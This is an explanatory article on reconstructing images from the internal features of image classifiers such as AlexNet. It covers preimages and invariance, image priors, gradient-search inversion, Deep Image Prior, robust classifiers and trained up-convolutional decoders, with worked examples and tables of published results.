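# Learned decoder networks for inverting image-classifier features

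## What it means to turn features back into an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "apple" or "school bus". Most classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, which process the picture through a chain of layers. Each layer applies a simple calculation to a list of numbers and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training on a large collection of labelled pictures sets the constants in these calculations. The numbers that a layer computes for a given picture are that picture's *features* at that layer, also called its "activations" or "representation".

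Feature inversion is the attempt to reconstruct an image from the features a classifier computed for it. Researchers do it mostly to find out what information the classifier keeps, because nobody can tell by looking at 4,096 numbers whether they still encode the colour of a car. One method is to train a second network, a *decoder*, on many pairs of features and images until it can produce an image from new features. But the decoder also learns regularities in its training images, such as that skies are usually blue and dogs usually have two eyes. The colour of a convincing car in the output may therefore come from the features, or only from what cars tend to look like.

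### AlexNet as an example

The early inversion experiments mostly used AlexNet, the network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to win the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position, each filter produces one number, which is large where the patch underneath resembles the filter's pattern. The output is a stack of grids, one per filter, and each position in a grid still corresponds to a place in the picture. A fully connected layer has no grid, and each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all its inputs. Between layers, rectification replaces every negative number with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood of a grid. The last layer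 produces 1,000 *logits*, one score per class, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities that add up to one.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders for a nearly identical copy of AlexNet. Their listing of its layers gives these sizes, counted after any pooling:

| Stage | Shape | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
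| Input picture | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 |
| CONV1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 |
| CONV2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 |
| CONV3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 |
| CONV4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 |
| CONV5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 |
| FC6 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| FC8 (logits) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Why many pictures share the same features

A *preimage* of a set of features is any image that the classifier maps to exactly those features. The original photograph is one preimage, but there must be many others. The classifier's input consists of 154,587 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so specifying an image takes about 1.24 million bits. A thousand logits stored as 32-bit numbers hold at most 32,000 bits. Each set of logits that occurs therefore has, on average, more than 2 to the power of 1.2 million preimages, nearly all of which look like static.

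The network's calculations determine which images share the same features. Rectification discards how far below zero a number was, and max-pooling discards where in the neighbourhood the largest number was. Training also favours features that vary little with pose, since these help a classifier label flamingos in any pose. A change to the image that leaves the features the same is an *invariance*. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, found that AlexNet's deeper layers are invariant to progressively larger deformations. Their reconstructions of a flamingo from the last two layers contain several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and sizes.

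Invariance can only build up from layer to layer. As Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, once two inputs have the same features at one layer, all later layers compute from identical numbers and cannot recover the difference between the inputs.

The logits alone don't determine the picture, even in a network whose layers lose no information. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) examines fully invertible networks. The complete final output of such a network determines the picture exactly, but only some of the numbers in it serve as logits. If one keeps the logits, replaces the remaining numbers with those from another picture and runs the network backwards, the resulting picture can have completely different content and exactly the same logits.

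Preimages can also be unrecognizable to people. Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the features nearly matched those of a natural image. When people sorted the resulting images into 16 categories, they did little better than chance on those made from late layers, while the networks still classified them as reliably as the natural images. AlexNet was one of the networks, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to late layers of a single network are similarly unrecognizable, but that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognizable. So some of the image variation that one network's features leave undetermined seems to be specific to that network.

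### The image prior and the posterior

All preimages of a set of features fit those features equally well, so choosing among them requires an *image prior*, which is knowledge or an assumption about which images are likely before anyone looks at the features. The prior can be as simple as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or it can be what a decoder has learned from a million photographs. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the weight of their prior, the features still matched very accurately, but the picture barely resembled a natural image.

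Probability theory makes the division of labour precise. Write x for an image and φ for its features. The prior is p(x), the probability of each image before the features are known. What one would like to have is the *posterior* p(x | φ), the probability of each image given the features. Bayes' theorem gives

p(x | φ) ∝ p(x) p(φ | x),

where p(φ | x) is the probability that image x yields features φ, and ∝ means "proportional to" (dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to one).

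A trained classifier normally gives the same features every time for the same image, so p(φ | x) is 1 if x is a preimage of φ and 0 if it is not. The formula therefore assigns zero probability to images that are not preimages and keeps the preimages in the same proportions as under the prior. If a picture of a red apple was twice as probable under the prior as the same picture with a green apple, and both are preimages, the red one is still twice as probable given the features.

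Dosovitskiy and Brox set up the problem this way, but found it infeasible to apply Bayes' theorem directly because that requires the probability of every natural image. Their decoder instead estimates a single image, the average of all natural images that could have produced the features, weighted by probability.

### Two kinds of inverse

A method that returns one picture needs a standard of success, and there are two quite different ones in use. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox, in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, wrote both down. With Φ for the classifier's calculation up to the chosen layer:

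- A feature-matching inverse takes features φ and returns an image x̂ such that Φ(x̂) ≈ φ.
- An image-matching inverse takes the features Φ(x) of an image x and returns an image x̂ such that x̂ ≈ x.

A feature-matching inverse can in principle be perfect, because any image with the right features will do, and the original photograph is one. Even a perfect match can be useless, though, as the noise-like images of Feather and colleagues show. An image-matching inverse cannot be perfect if two images share the same features, because it receives the same input for both and can return only one output. At best it returns a good compromise, and what makes a compromise good depends on how closeness is measured. The usual measure is pixel error, often the sum of squared differences over all pixels.

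*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) divides inversion methods into optimization-based and learning-based ones. In early work, optimization-based methods used gradient search on the pixels of one image to match the target features, while learning-based methods trained a decoder on pixel error to match the original image. Later decoders combine the two goals.

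### An apple of unknown colour

Suppose a feature records "apple" but nothing about colour, and that 70% of apples with this feature are red and 30% are green. Let red be (1, 0) and green be (0, 1), and let the error be the sum of the squared differences in the two coordinates. Giving red for a green apple, or green for a red one, then gives an error of 1² + 1² = 2.

A decoder could output the average colour, (0.7, 0.3), which is a muddy mixture of red and green. Its squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for a red apple and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 for a green apple. The expected error is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.

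Always giving red is right for seven apples in ten and produces an error of 2 on each of the other three, so the expected error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60.

Finally, a decoder could pick a colour at random, red with probability 0.7 and green with probability 0.3. Its pick differs from the apple's actual colour with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Each mismatch gives a loss of 2, so the expected loss is 0.84.

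The muddy colour has the lowest expected error of any fixed colour, because the expected error of a fixed output is 0.42 plus its squared distance from the average. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, explain that for images, the output with the least expected squared error is always the mean of the posterior, and a mean of valid images is often not a valid image. For example, averaging many pictures whose edges lie in slightly different places produces a blur.

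They also propose measuring realism by how often the best possible observer could tell a method's outputs from real examples. That success rate is ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, no apple has the muddy colour, so a method that always outputs it has d = 1. A method that always outputs red gives red a probability of 100% instead of 70%, so d = 0.3. Random draws match the real distribution, so d = 0.

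| Output | Expected squared error | Best observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.42 | 100% |
| Always red | 0.60 | 65% |
| Random draw, 70% red | 0.84 | 50% (pure guessing) |

The ranking by realism is the reverse of the ranking by error. The middle row is also somewhat suspect, because each red apple looks fine on its own but green apples never appear. Blau and Michaeli found the same problem when they removed noise from a mix of digit images and blank images. Choosing the most probable original for each noisy image produced more blanks as the noise increased.

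The error of 0.84 is twice 0.42 because, as Blau and Michaeli proved, random draws from the posterior always have exactly twice the smallest possible expected squared error. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on generative models that turn one distribution of images into another, covers the cases between these two errors. For its samplers, whose outputs have the correct mean, the error is the minimum plus the variance of the sampler's outputs. If that variance is zero, the sampler always returns the posterior mean.

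Both sharp outputs in the example show a colour that the feature did not determine. Such a detail is *invented*, even when it happens to be right. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower concept for image restoration, defining a hallucination as a realistic-looking detail that the original image does not have. The paper traces hallucinations to the same cause, that many possible originals fit one measurement, and proves that perfect realism at least doubles the smallest uncertainty any method could achieve, measured by the entropy of the error. This definition suits a doctor who wants a correct scan, but it is too narrow for someone studying a classifier, because a decoder can guess correctly that an apple was red when the features did not encode its colour.

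A single sharp image of a red apple looks the same whether the feature recorded the colour or the decoder guessed it. Ten samples, seven red and three green, show that the feature did not determine the colour. A muddy average is weaker evidence, since the apple itself could have been that colour. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) made a related objection to learned inverses, that an "average pre-image" may show less about the ambiguity than samples would. Later decoders drew samples, and *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) shows such samples beside squared-error reconstructions for each layer. Ten red apples in a row could mean that the feature recorded red, but they could also mean that the sampler has collapsed or that its training pictures contained no green apples.

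AlexNet's features hold more colour than those in the example. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photographed red apple to green and to blue, and their decoder recovered the colours from FC8. The blue apple is the strongest evidence, because a guess based on typical apples would hardly be blue. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale copies of the pictures, and these decoders produced colour anyway. They often got sky, sea, grass and trees right, left some other areas grey, and occasionally gave something the wrong colour. That colour must have come from the prior, because the greyscale copies had none. With a layer of a trained classifier, nobody knows in advance whether a detail in a reconstruction came from the features or from the prior.

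## Searching for a matching image by gradient descent

The method that Mahendran and Vedaldi published in 2014 needs no second network. It leaves the classifier as it is and treats the pixels of one image as the unknowns. The steps are:

1. Pass a photograph through the classifier and record its features at the chosen layer. These are the target.
2. Fill a new image with random noise.
3. Pass the new image through the classifier and measure how far its features are from the target.
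4. Add a penalty for pixel patterns that are rare in photographs.
5. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower this total, and move all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few hundred times.

The rates of change in step 5 make up the gradient. Backpropagation, the calculation normally used to adjust a network's constants during training, computes them. Here the constants stay fixed and the image changes instead. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used momentum, so each move is 0.9 times the previous move plus a small step against the current gradient.

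The search does not use the photograph after step 1, so everything in the result must come from the features, the starting noise or the penalty.

### The objective

With Φ as before, let Φ₀ be the target features and x the current image after subtraction of the average training image. The total to minimize is

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first term is the feature error, divided by ‖Φ₀‖² to make it comparable between layers with large and small feature values. The constant σ scales the image to the typical magnitude of a photograph, because AlexNet's first layers work properly only in that range. The two λ weights set how much each penalty counts.

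R_α(x) is the sum of the sixth powers of all pixel values. Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its contribution by 64, so the term hardly affects pixels with ordinary values but stops any pixel's value from growing without limit.

R_V(x) is the total-variation penalty, which compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_V(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^{β/2},

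where i is the row, j is the column, and the sum runs over all pixels. For colour pictures the three colour channels each contribute such a sum. Static has a very high total variation and a uniform grey square has none.

The exponent β determines how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with that for a gradual one. Suppose that brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 for a single jump and 10 × 0.1 = 1 for ten steps of 0.1, so the two edges are penalised equally. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the ten steps, which favours blur.

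Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless used β = 2, because β = 1 left isolated spikes in the picture. AlexNet's filters and pooling sample the image at intervals, and with β = 1 the penalty is lowest when the change needed to match a sample is sharp and confined to a tiny spot. The larger exponent removed the spikes but also blurred the edges. Some of the softness of their reconstructions thus comes from the penalty rather than from what AlexNet discards.

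### AlexNet layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from their features at each of 20 stages of AlexNet, counting rectification, pooling and normalization as separate stages. They ran every reconstruction with each of three weights for the total-variation penalty. The table gives the average distance between the features of the reconstruction and the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs. Bold marks the weight they preferred for each layer. The CONV1 to CONV5 values are for features before rectification and pooling.

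| Layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| CONV2 | **12.4%** | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| CONV3 | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| CONV4 | 14.9% | **13.3%** | 23.3% |
| CONV5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| FC6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
| FC7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | **17.1%** |
| FC8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

The search matches features most closely at FC8, but the pictures it produces there look least like the photographs. A thousand logits are easier to match than tens of thousands of features, so a low feature error is a poor measure of how much of the picture the search has recovered.

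Reconstructions from the first few layers are nearly copies of the photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers are still faithful but fuzzier. FC6 and FC7 yield arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original, and some of these parts are still identifiable at FC8. An abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes also leaves distinctive traces at every layer, so the features encode more than class information.

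Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty weights partly by eye, preferring pictures that people could interpret, and the weight for CONV5 and beyond is 100 times the weight for CONV1. This weakens the comparison between layers, because the growing fuzziness reflects both the change in features and the stronger penalty.

They also reconstructed pictures from only some of the features. AlexNet's early filters form two groups that do not exchange information until the third convolutional layer. Reconstructions from one group showed broad areas of colour, and those from the other showed fine detail in brightness, although nobody had designed the network to separate colour from detail.

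### Several reconstructions of one feature vector

Running the search again from different noise gives a different picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons in the extended version of their paper. Gradient descent can stop in different local minima depending on where it starts. More fundamentally, if a layer ignores some change to an image, the versions with and without that change match the target features equally well. Comparing the pictures can therefore reveal the layer's invariances, which is how Mahendran and Vedaldi found the growing deformations and the repeated flamingos.

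The goal was to find images that differ from the original but have the same features, so success was measured by feature error rather than pixel error.

Differences between the reconstructions are good evidence of invariance if all of them match the target closely. Agreement is weaker evidence because every run uses the same penalty, which makes all the pictures smooth whether or not the features encode smoothness. The runs are also not samples from the posterior. If seven searches out of ten produced a red apple, that would not mean red is 70% probable, because the share also depends on how many starting images lead to a red solution.

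The features can constrain the reconstructed image only loosely. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran the search on ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, for 16 images with three starts each. Each run took 2,000 steps and used a total-variation penalty and small random shifts of the image. Shu compared features and pixels by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and near 0 for unrelated ones. When the reconstructions were passed back through the classifier, their features had a similarity of 0.958 to the target. Their pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to the original photograph, and reconstructions from different starts had a similarity of 0.101 to each other. Pixel similarity is a harsh test because moving an object slightly can lower it a great deal, but these values are close to those of unrelated pictures.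 Each search took about 24 seconds.

### Why the search needs a prior

A search without a penalty usually ends at one of the noise-like preimages, partly because training shapes a classifier's responses only to photographs. Its responses to other inputs, which vastly outnumber photographs, are largely accidental.

Another reason is that the gradient of the feature error leaves most of the starting noise in place. At any step, at most 1,000 independent patterns of small pixel changes can affect AlexNet's 1,000 logits, and the gradient is always a mixture of these patterns. Since the image consists of 154,587 numbers, each step leaves it unchanged in at least 153,587 independent directions.

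The same thing happens when the search starts from a photograph. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its features nearly matched those of another. They used features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, and no penalty. The adjusted photograph still looked almost exactly as it had before.

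The features may still contain recognizable information about the target. The adjusted photograph contains a faint, carefully tuned pattern that would almost never occur in a real one, so a good image prior would give the adjusted photograph a very low probability. The target might then be the only likely preimage left. The unpenalized search shows that strange images can match the target's features, but not how well the features distinguish one ordinary photograph from another.

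A smoothness penalty describes ordinary photographs only crudely. Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to their own search on AlexNet and asked 20 people to identify the resulting images. The penalties made more of the images recognizable, but people still recognized far more of the natural photographs.

### An untrained network as the prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced the penalty with the structure of a second network. This network f takes a fixed block of random numbers z and produces an image. The search changes the network's constants θ instead of the pixels:

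θ* = argmin over θ of ‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖², and the reconstruction is f_θ*(z).

The network starts with random weights and has never processed a photograph. The search fits it to a single set of features and must start over for the next set, so the network is not a decoder.

The default network has two million parameters and can produce almost any image, including noise. To investigate why it still works as a prior, Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. Gradient descent reproduced the first two much faster than the last two. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere, which makes repeated texture easy to produce and unrelated pixels hard. The prior therefore depends on when the search stops. When fitted to a JPEG with compression artifacts, the network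 had restored most of the image without the artifacts after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced them too.

Ulyanov and colleagues then inverted AlexNet's features from CONV1 to FC8 and compared the results with the total-variation penalty and Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained decoder. The untrained network gave much clearer pictures than total variation, especially at FC6 and FC7, where total variation still left noise. They found its pictures at least as easy to interpret as the decoder's, which tended towards an average. They judged this by eye, so the comparison is weaker than a measured one.

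An advantage of the untrained network is that it has no information about which objects go with which colours, so if it produces a blue sky, it cannot be adding the blue because skies are usually blue. It does still invent detail. For example, when Ulyanov and colleagues removed part of a picture, the network filled the gap with textures from the surroundings. A plausible texture in a feature inversion may likewise come from the network's tendency to repeat patterns.

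### Classifiers trained against small perturbations

Engstrom and colleagues left the search without any prior and changed the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels that people can barely see but that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training looks for the worst such change to each training picture and teaches the classifier to give the right answer anyway:

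minimize over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y).

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for a training picture, y for its correct class, δ for the perturbation and L for the classification error. For pixel values between 0 and 1, ε is 3. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value of each pixel by about two brightness levels out of 255.

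The unpenalized search works much better on the resulting "robust" classifier. Starting from either noise or another photograph, it produced a picture that resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. This also held for random geometric patterns and objects from classes absent from the classifier's training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph. The search came close to the target features under a small limit with the standard classifier, but with the robust one it needed a limit far larger than ε, the bound on the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training makes the features hard to change with imperceptible edits, so the search has to change the picture visibly.

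They argue that penalties and trained decoders make an inversion less faithful to the classifier, since part of the result comes from the added component. Their own reconstructions do avoid this problem, but they describe a different classifier. On the full ImageNet task, the robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of test pictures correctly, against 76.13% for the standard one. Its features may be easy to invert because it has learned different features, and its reconstructions can't settle what the standard network kept. (The 2021 paper on feedforward inversion later used a trained decoder on robust classifiers.)

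In experiments that support the basic finding, Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made the matched images more recognizable to people than the smoothness penalty did. Training with random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit. Even with adversarial training, images from late layers were not fully recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained classifiers, those that withstood attacks better did not have significantly more recognizable images, so the benefit may not come from robustness itself.

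### How far the features can move

All of these experiments test which images match a single set of features. In *Readout Representation* (October 2025), Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani instead studied how many different sets of features lead back to a single image. They added random noise to a photograph's features, ran the search with the noisy features as the target, and checked whether it recovered the original photograph.

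They measured distance as one minus the correlation coefficient. This correlation distance is 0 for two identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. To move features h by a distance c, they added noise with variance

σ² ≈ Var(h) × (1/(1 − c)² − 1).

At a feature distance of c = 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. The experiments tested ten distances from 0.1 to 0.99 on 64 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 steps per search. Deep Image Prior was chosen as the image prior because trained image generators, such as diffusion models, would have added knowledge of typical photographs. A photograph counted as recovered if the correlation distance between its pixels and the reconstruction's was below 0.1. The "representation size" is the largest feature distance at which the photograph was still recovered.

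The main test case was VGG19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers. The middle column gives the standard number of features for a 224 × 224 picture.

| Where the noise went in | Numbers | Average representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with no classifier | 150,528 | 0.32 |
| conv1_1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| conv2_1 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| conv3_1 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| conv4_1 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
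| conv5_1 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

Recovery from such heavy noise is possible because the early layers are highly redundant. They represent about 150,000 pixel values with up to three million features, so a random change to the features almost never corresponds to a change in the picture. The search can only return an image, so it filters out most of the noise. Similarly, a straight line fitted to thousands of scattered points can be accurate even though every point may be far off. Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more features generally had larger representation sizes, although the relationship weakened in deep layers.

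The first row of the table is a control for the prior, with noise added directly to the pixels. Deep Image Prior alone recovered photographs up to an average distance of 0.32, so it cannot explain the values of 0.73 to 0.81. It could explain much of the 0.40 at conv4_1, where the distance also varied widely between photographs (standard deviation 0.30). At conv5_1, the search did not meet the threshold for some photographs even with little or no noise.

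Onoo and colleagues moved the features in random directions, so a large representation size does not mean that every set of features within that distance leads back to the photograph. The features of another photograph might also lie within that distance, and a search aimed at them would probably return something like that other photograph. The result concerns accidental errors in the features, and Onoo and colleagues suggest it may help explain why researchers can reconstruct pictures from noisy brain recordings.

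Onoo and colleagues also found, in a small sample, that eight photographs VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes in late layers than eight it misclassified. Pictures of pure noise had a size of zero at every layer. They take this as a sign that representation size reflects what the classifier has learned. But Ulyanov and colleagues had shown that Deep Image Prior is slow to produce noise whatever the target, so the zeros may come from the prior and not from VGG19.

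## Decoders trained on pixel error: AlexNet and its successors

In a study posted in 2015 and published in 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to reconstruct ImageNet training photographs from the features AlexNet computed for them. A trained decoder needs only a single pass to invert a new set of features, whereas a search has to start from scratch each time. Each decoder works for only one layer, so they trained a separate one for every layer they studied.

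### The up-convolutional decoder

AlexNet shrinks a picture step by step, so a decoder has to enlarge a small grid of numbers step by step. Dosovitskiy and Brox used up-convolutional layers for this. Such a layer does two things:

1. It replaces each number in the grid with a 2 × 2 block that has the number in its top left corner and zeros in the other three places. The grid is now twice as wide and twice as high.
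2. It slides filters across the enlarged grid, as an ordinary convolutional layer does. A 5 × 5 filter always covers several of the original numbers, so each output is a weighted mixture of them, and the gaps fill up.

The 1,000 logits in FC8 have no spatial arrangement, so its decoder begins with three fully connected layers that produce a rough layout from them.

| Step | Shape of the output | How many numbers |
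|---|---|---|
| Input: FC8 logits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each | 4,096 |
| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 | 4,096 |
| Up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 | 16,384 |
| Up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| Up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 |
| Up-convolution 5: the picture | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 |

A leaky rectification follows each layer. It multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, whereas AlexNet's rectification replaces them with zero. The layer sizes imply about 40 million trainable weights, about 38 million of them in the fully connected layers. These weights store whatever the decoder has learned about typical photographs.

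Features from AlexNet's convolutional layers are still arranged by position in the image, so the decoders for those layers start with three convolutional layers instead. Training took from 15 passes through the ImageNet photographs for the shallower decoders to 60 for the deeper ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the decoders on ImageNet's separate validation photographs.

A trained decoder took about 5 milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor. Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported 6 seconds for their search, which is 1,200 times as long. This comparison leaves out training time, so the decoder saves time overall only when there are many pictures to invert. The decoder also never needs the gradient of the network it inverts, because it can be trained on pairs of images and features alone.

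### Why the best output is an average

Training adjusts the decoder's weights w to minimize the total squared pixel error over all training pairs:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(φᵢ, w)‖².

Here xᵢ is a photograph, φᵢ its features and f the decoder. To find the best possible output, take all the natural images that share one set of features φ₀. The decoder receives the same input for all of them, so it must return the same picture c for all of them. Let m be their average, weighted by how probable each image is. For any image x in the group, the error x − c is the sum of x − m and m − c. Squaring and averaging over the group gives

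E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + 2(m − c) · E[x − m] + ‖m − c‖².

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out, and the first term does not depend on c. That leaves the last term, which is smallest when c = m. The best decoder therefore returns, for each set of features, the average of the images that produce them, for the same reason that the muddy colour had the lowest error in the apple example. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image. It does not require a hand-written image prior, because the training photographs determine the probabilities in the average.

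When the features fix the position of an edge less precisely, the average has a wider blur around that edge. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore used the amount of blur to measure a layer's invariance.

The zebra example in their 2016 follow-up shows how strongly pixel error favours blur. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes by one stripe width makes every pixel as wrong as it can be. A plain grey picture is only half as wrong at every pixel, so it is half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are, although anyone would say the stripes are the better reconstruction.

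Blur is a less certain sign of missing information than the derivation suggests, because an actual decoder does not return exactly m. Its expected error is the sum of the spread of the images around their average, which depends on the features, and ‖m − c‖², which is the error added by the decoder itself. A test on new photographs measures only this sum, so a blurry picture may mean that the layer has discarded the details, or that the decoder is too small or too poorly trained to extract them.

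Sharp details can also mislead. If nearly every natural image with the given features has green grass, the average of those images has clean green grass, even if no feature encodes the colour.

### Colour from grey pictures

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested that last possibility on features whose contents are known. Researchers designed these features by hand before deep networks, so we can tell from their exact rules what they cannot contain. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) divides a picture into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions within each cell. SIFT picks out distinctive points and describes the area around each one. LBP (local binary patterns) compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and counts how often each pattern of brighter and darker neighbours occurs. Gradient search cannot invert LBP because a tiny change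 to a pixel usually leaves the counts unchanged, which gives the search no direction to follow.

They measured error as the distance between the original and the reconstruction, divided by the average distance between two different test photographs. A score of 1 is no better than returning another test photograph at random. The decoders scored 0.24 on HOG, 0.28 on SIFT and 0.38 on LBP. Two earlier methods did much worse on HOG. HOGgles, by Carl Vondrick and colleagues, scored 0.61, and the gradient search scored 0.63.

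By pixel error, the older methods barely improve on a method that ignores the features and always returns the average photograph, even though they produce recognizable outlines. The expected squared distance between two random photographs is twice that between a random photograph and the average one, so always returning the average would score about 1/√2, or 0.71.

Mahendran and Vedaldi had compared the same two older methods by feature error, and there the result was very different:

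| Method for inverting HOG | Pixel error | Feature error |
|---|---|---|
| HOGgles | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Gradient search | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Learned decoder | 0.24 | not measured |

Each group's method did best on the error it was designed to minimize, as Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge for theirs. The pixel errors also include differences in colour and overall brightness, about which the search had little or no information.

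The decoders' input features contained no colour because they were computed from greyscale copies of the photographs. The decoders learned to add colour because Dosovitskiy and Brox trained them to reproduce the colour originals.

One would expect this mix of right colours, grey areas and occasional wrong colours from an average over likely photographs. The texture of grass almost always goes with green, so the average is green. Clothes come in many colours, so their average is greyish. When an object has an unusual colour, the average shows the usual one, without any blur that would help the viewer notice the error.

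Decoders for HOG, SIFT and LBP usually produced the same colours, even though the three kinds of features have little in common. The decoders had learned from the same photographs to colour images in similar ways, so their agreement does not confirm that the colours are right.

Brightness is a harder case because HOG divides out the strength of the gradients in each neighbourhood, which should remove information about absolute brightness, yet dark regions came out dark. To test whether a trace of the brightness survived the division, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstructions hardly changed, which ruled this out. They suggest instead that the decoder adds up many small changes from dark to bright across the picture, and also uses its knowledge of what objects look like. Adding up the changes is decoding, since the features contain the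 direction of each change, while the knowledge of objects comes from the prior. They did not separate the two contributions, but found that the decoder needed layers that combine information over large regions to estimate the brightness well.

### What the decoders recovered from AlexNet

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs and lost fine detail gradually with depth. The pixel error roughly doubled between CONV5 and FC6. Reconstructions from FC7 and FC8 were blurry but still had the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places.

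This conflicts with the results of the gradient search, whose pictures from the same layers are sharper but have lost the colours and positions. Both sets of pictures come from the same features, so either the features retain the colours and positions or the decoder is supplying them. The explanation may be that the search never matched the features exactly. It stopped with a feature error of 8.5% at FC8, and colour may affect the logits by no more than that. A decoder trained on a million examples can learn which small feature differences go with which colours, while the smoothness penalty used in the search does not encode these associations.

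A decoder could get many colours right without any colour information, though, if the layer encodes the class well. For example, if the logits clearly indicate a flamingo, the bird is probably pink.

### The recoloured apple

Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiment with a recoloured apple distinguishes between the two explanations. They recoloured a photograph of an apple green and blue, so the three versions differ only in hue, and the decoder recovered different colours from FC8. Since a fixed decoder always returns the same picture for the same logits, the different colours must come from different logits.

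AlexNet's predictions also depended on the hue, so Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that colour can be very important for classification. AlexNet may encode colour less precisely for objects whose class does not depend on it, but one example, an apple, is not enough to tell.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested which logits hold the information about the picture. They decoded each set of logits twice more, once with the five largest set to zero and once with all the others set to zero. Removing the top five changed the result little, but keeping only the top five changed it a lot. So most of the information about the picture was in the scores of classes to which AlexNet gave low probabilities. They connect this with "dark knowledge", an idea of Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry more information than its answer. For example, a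 slightly higher score than usual for "tennis ball" may indicate that an apple is green.

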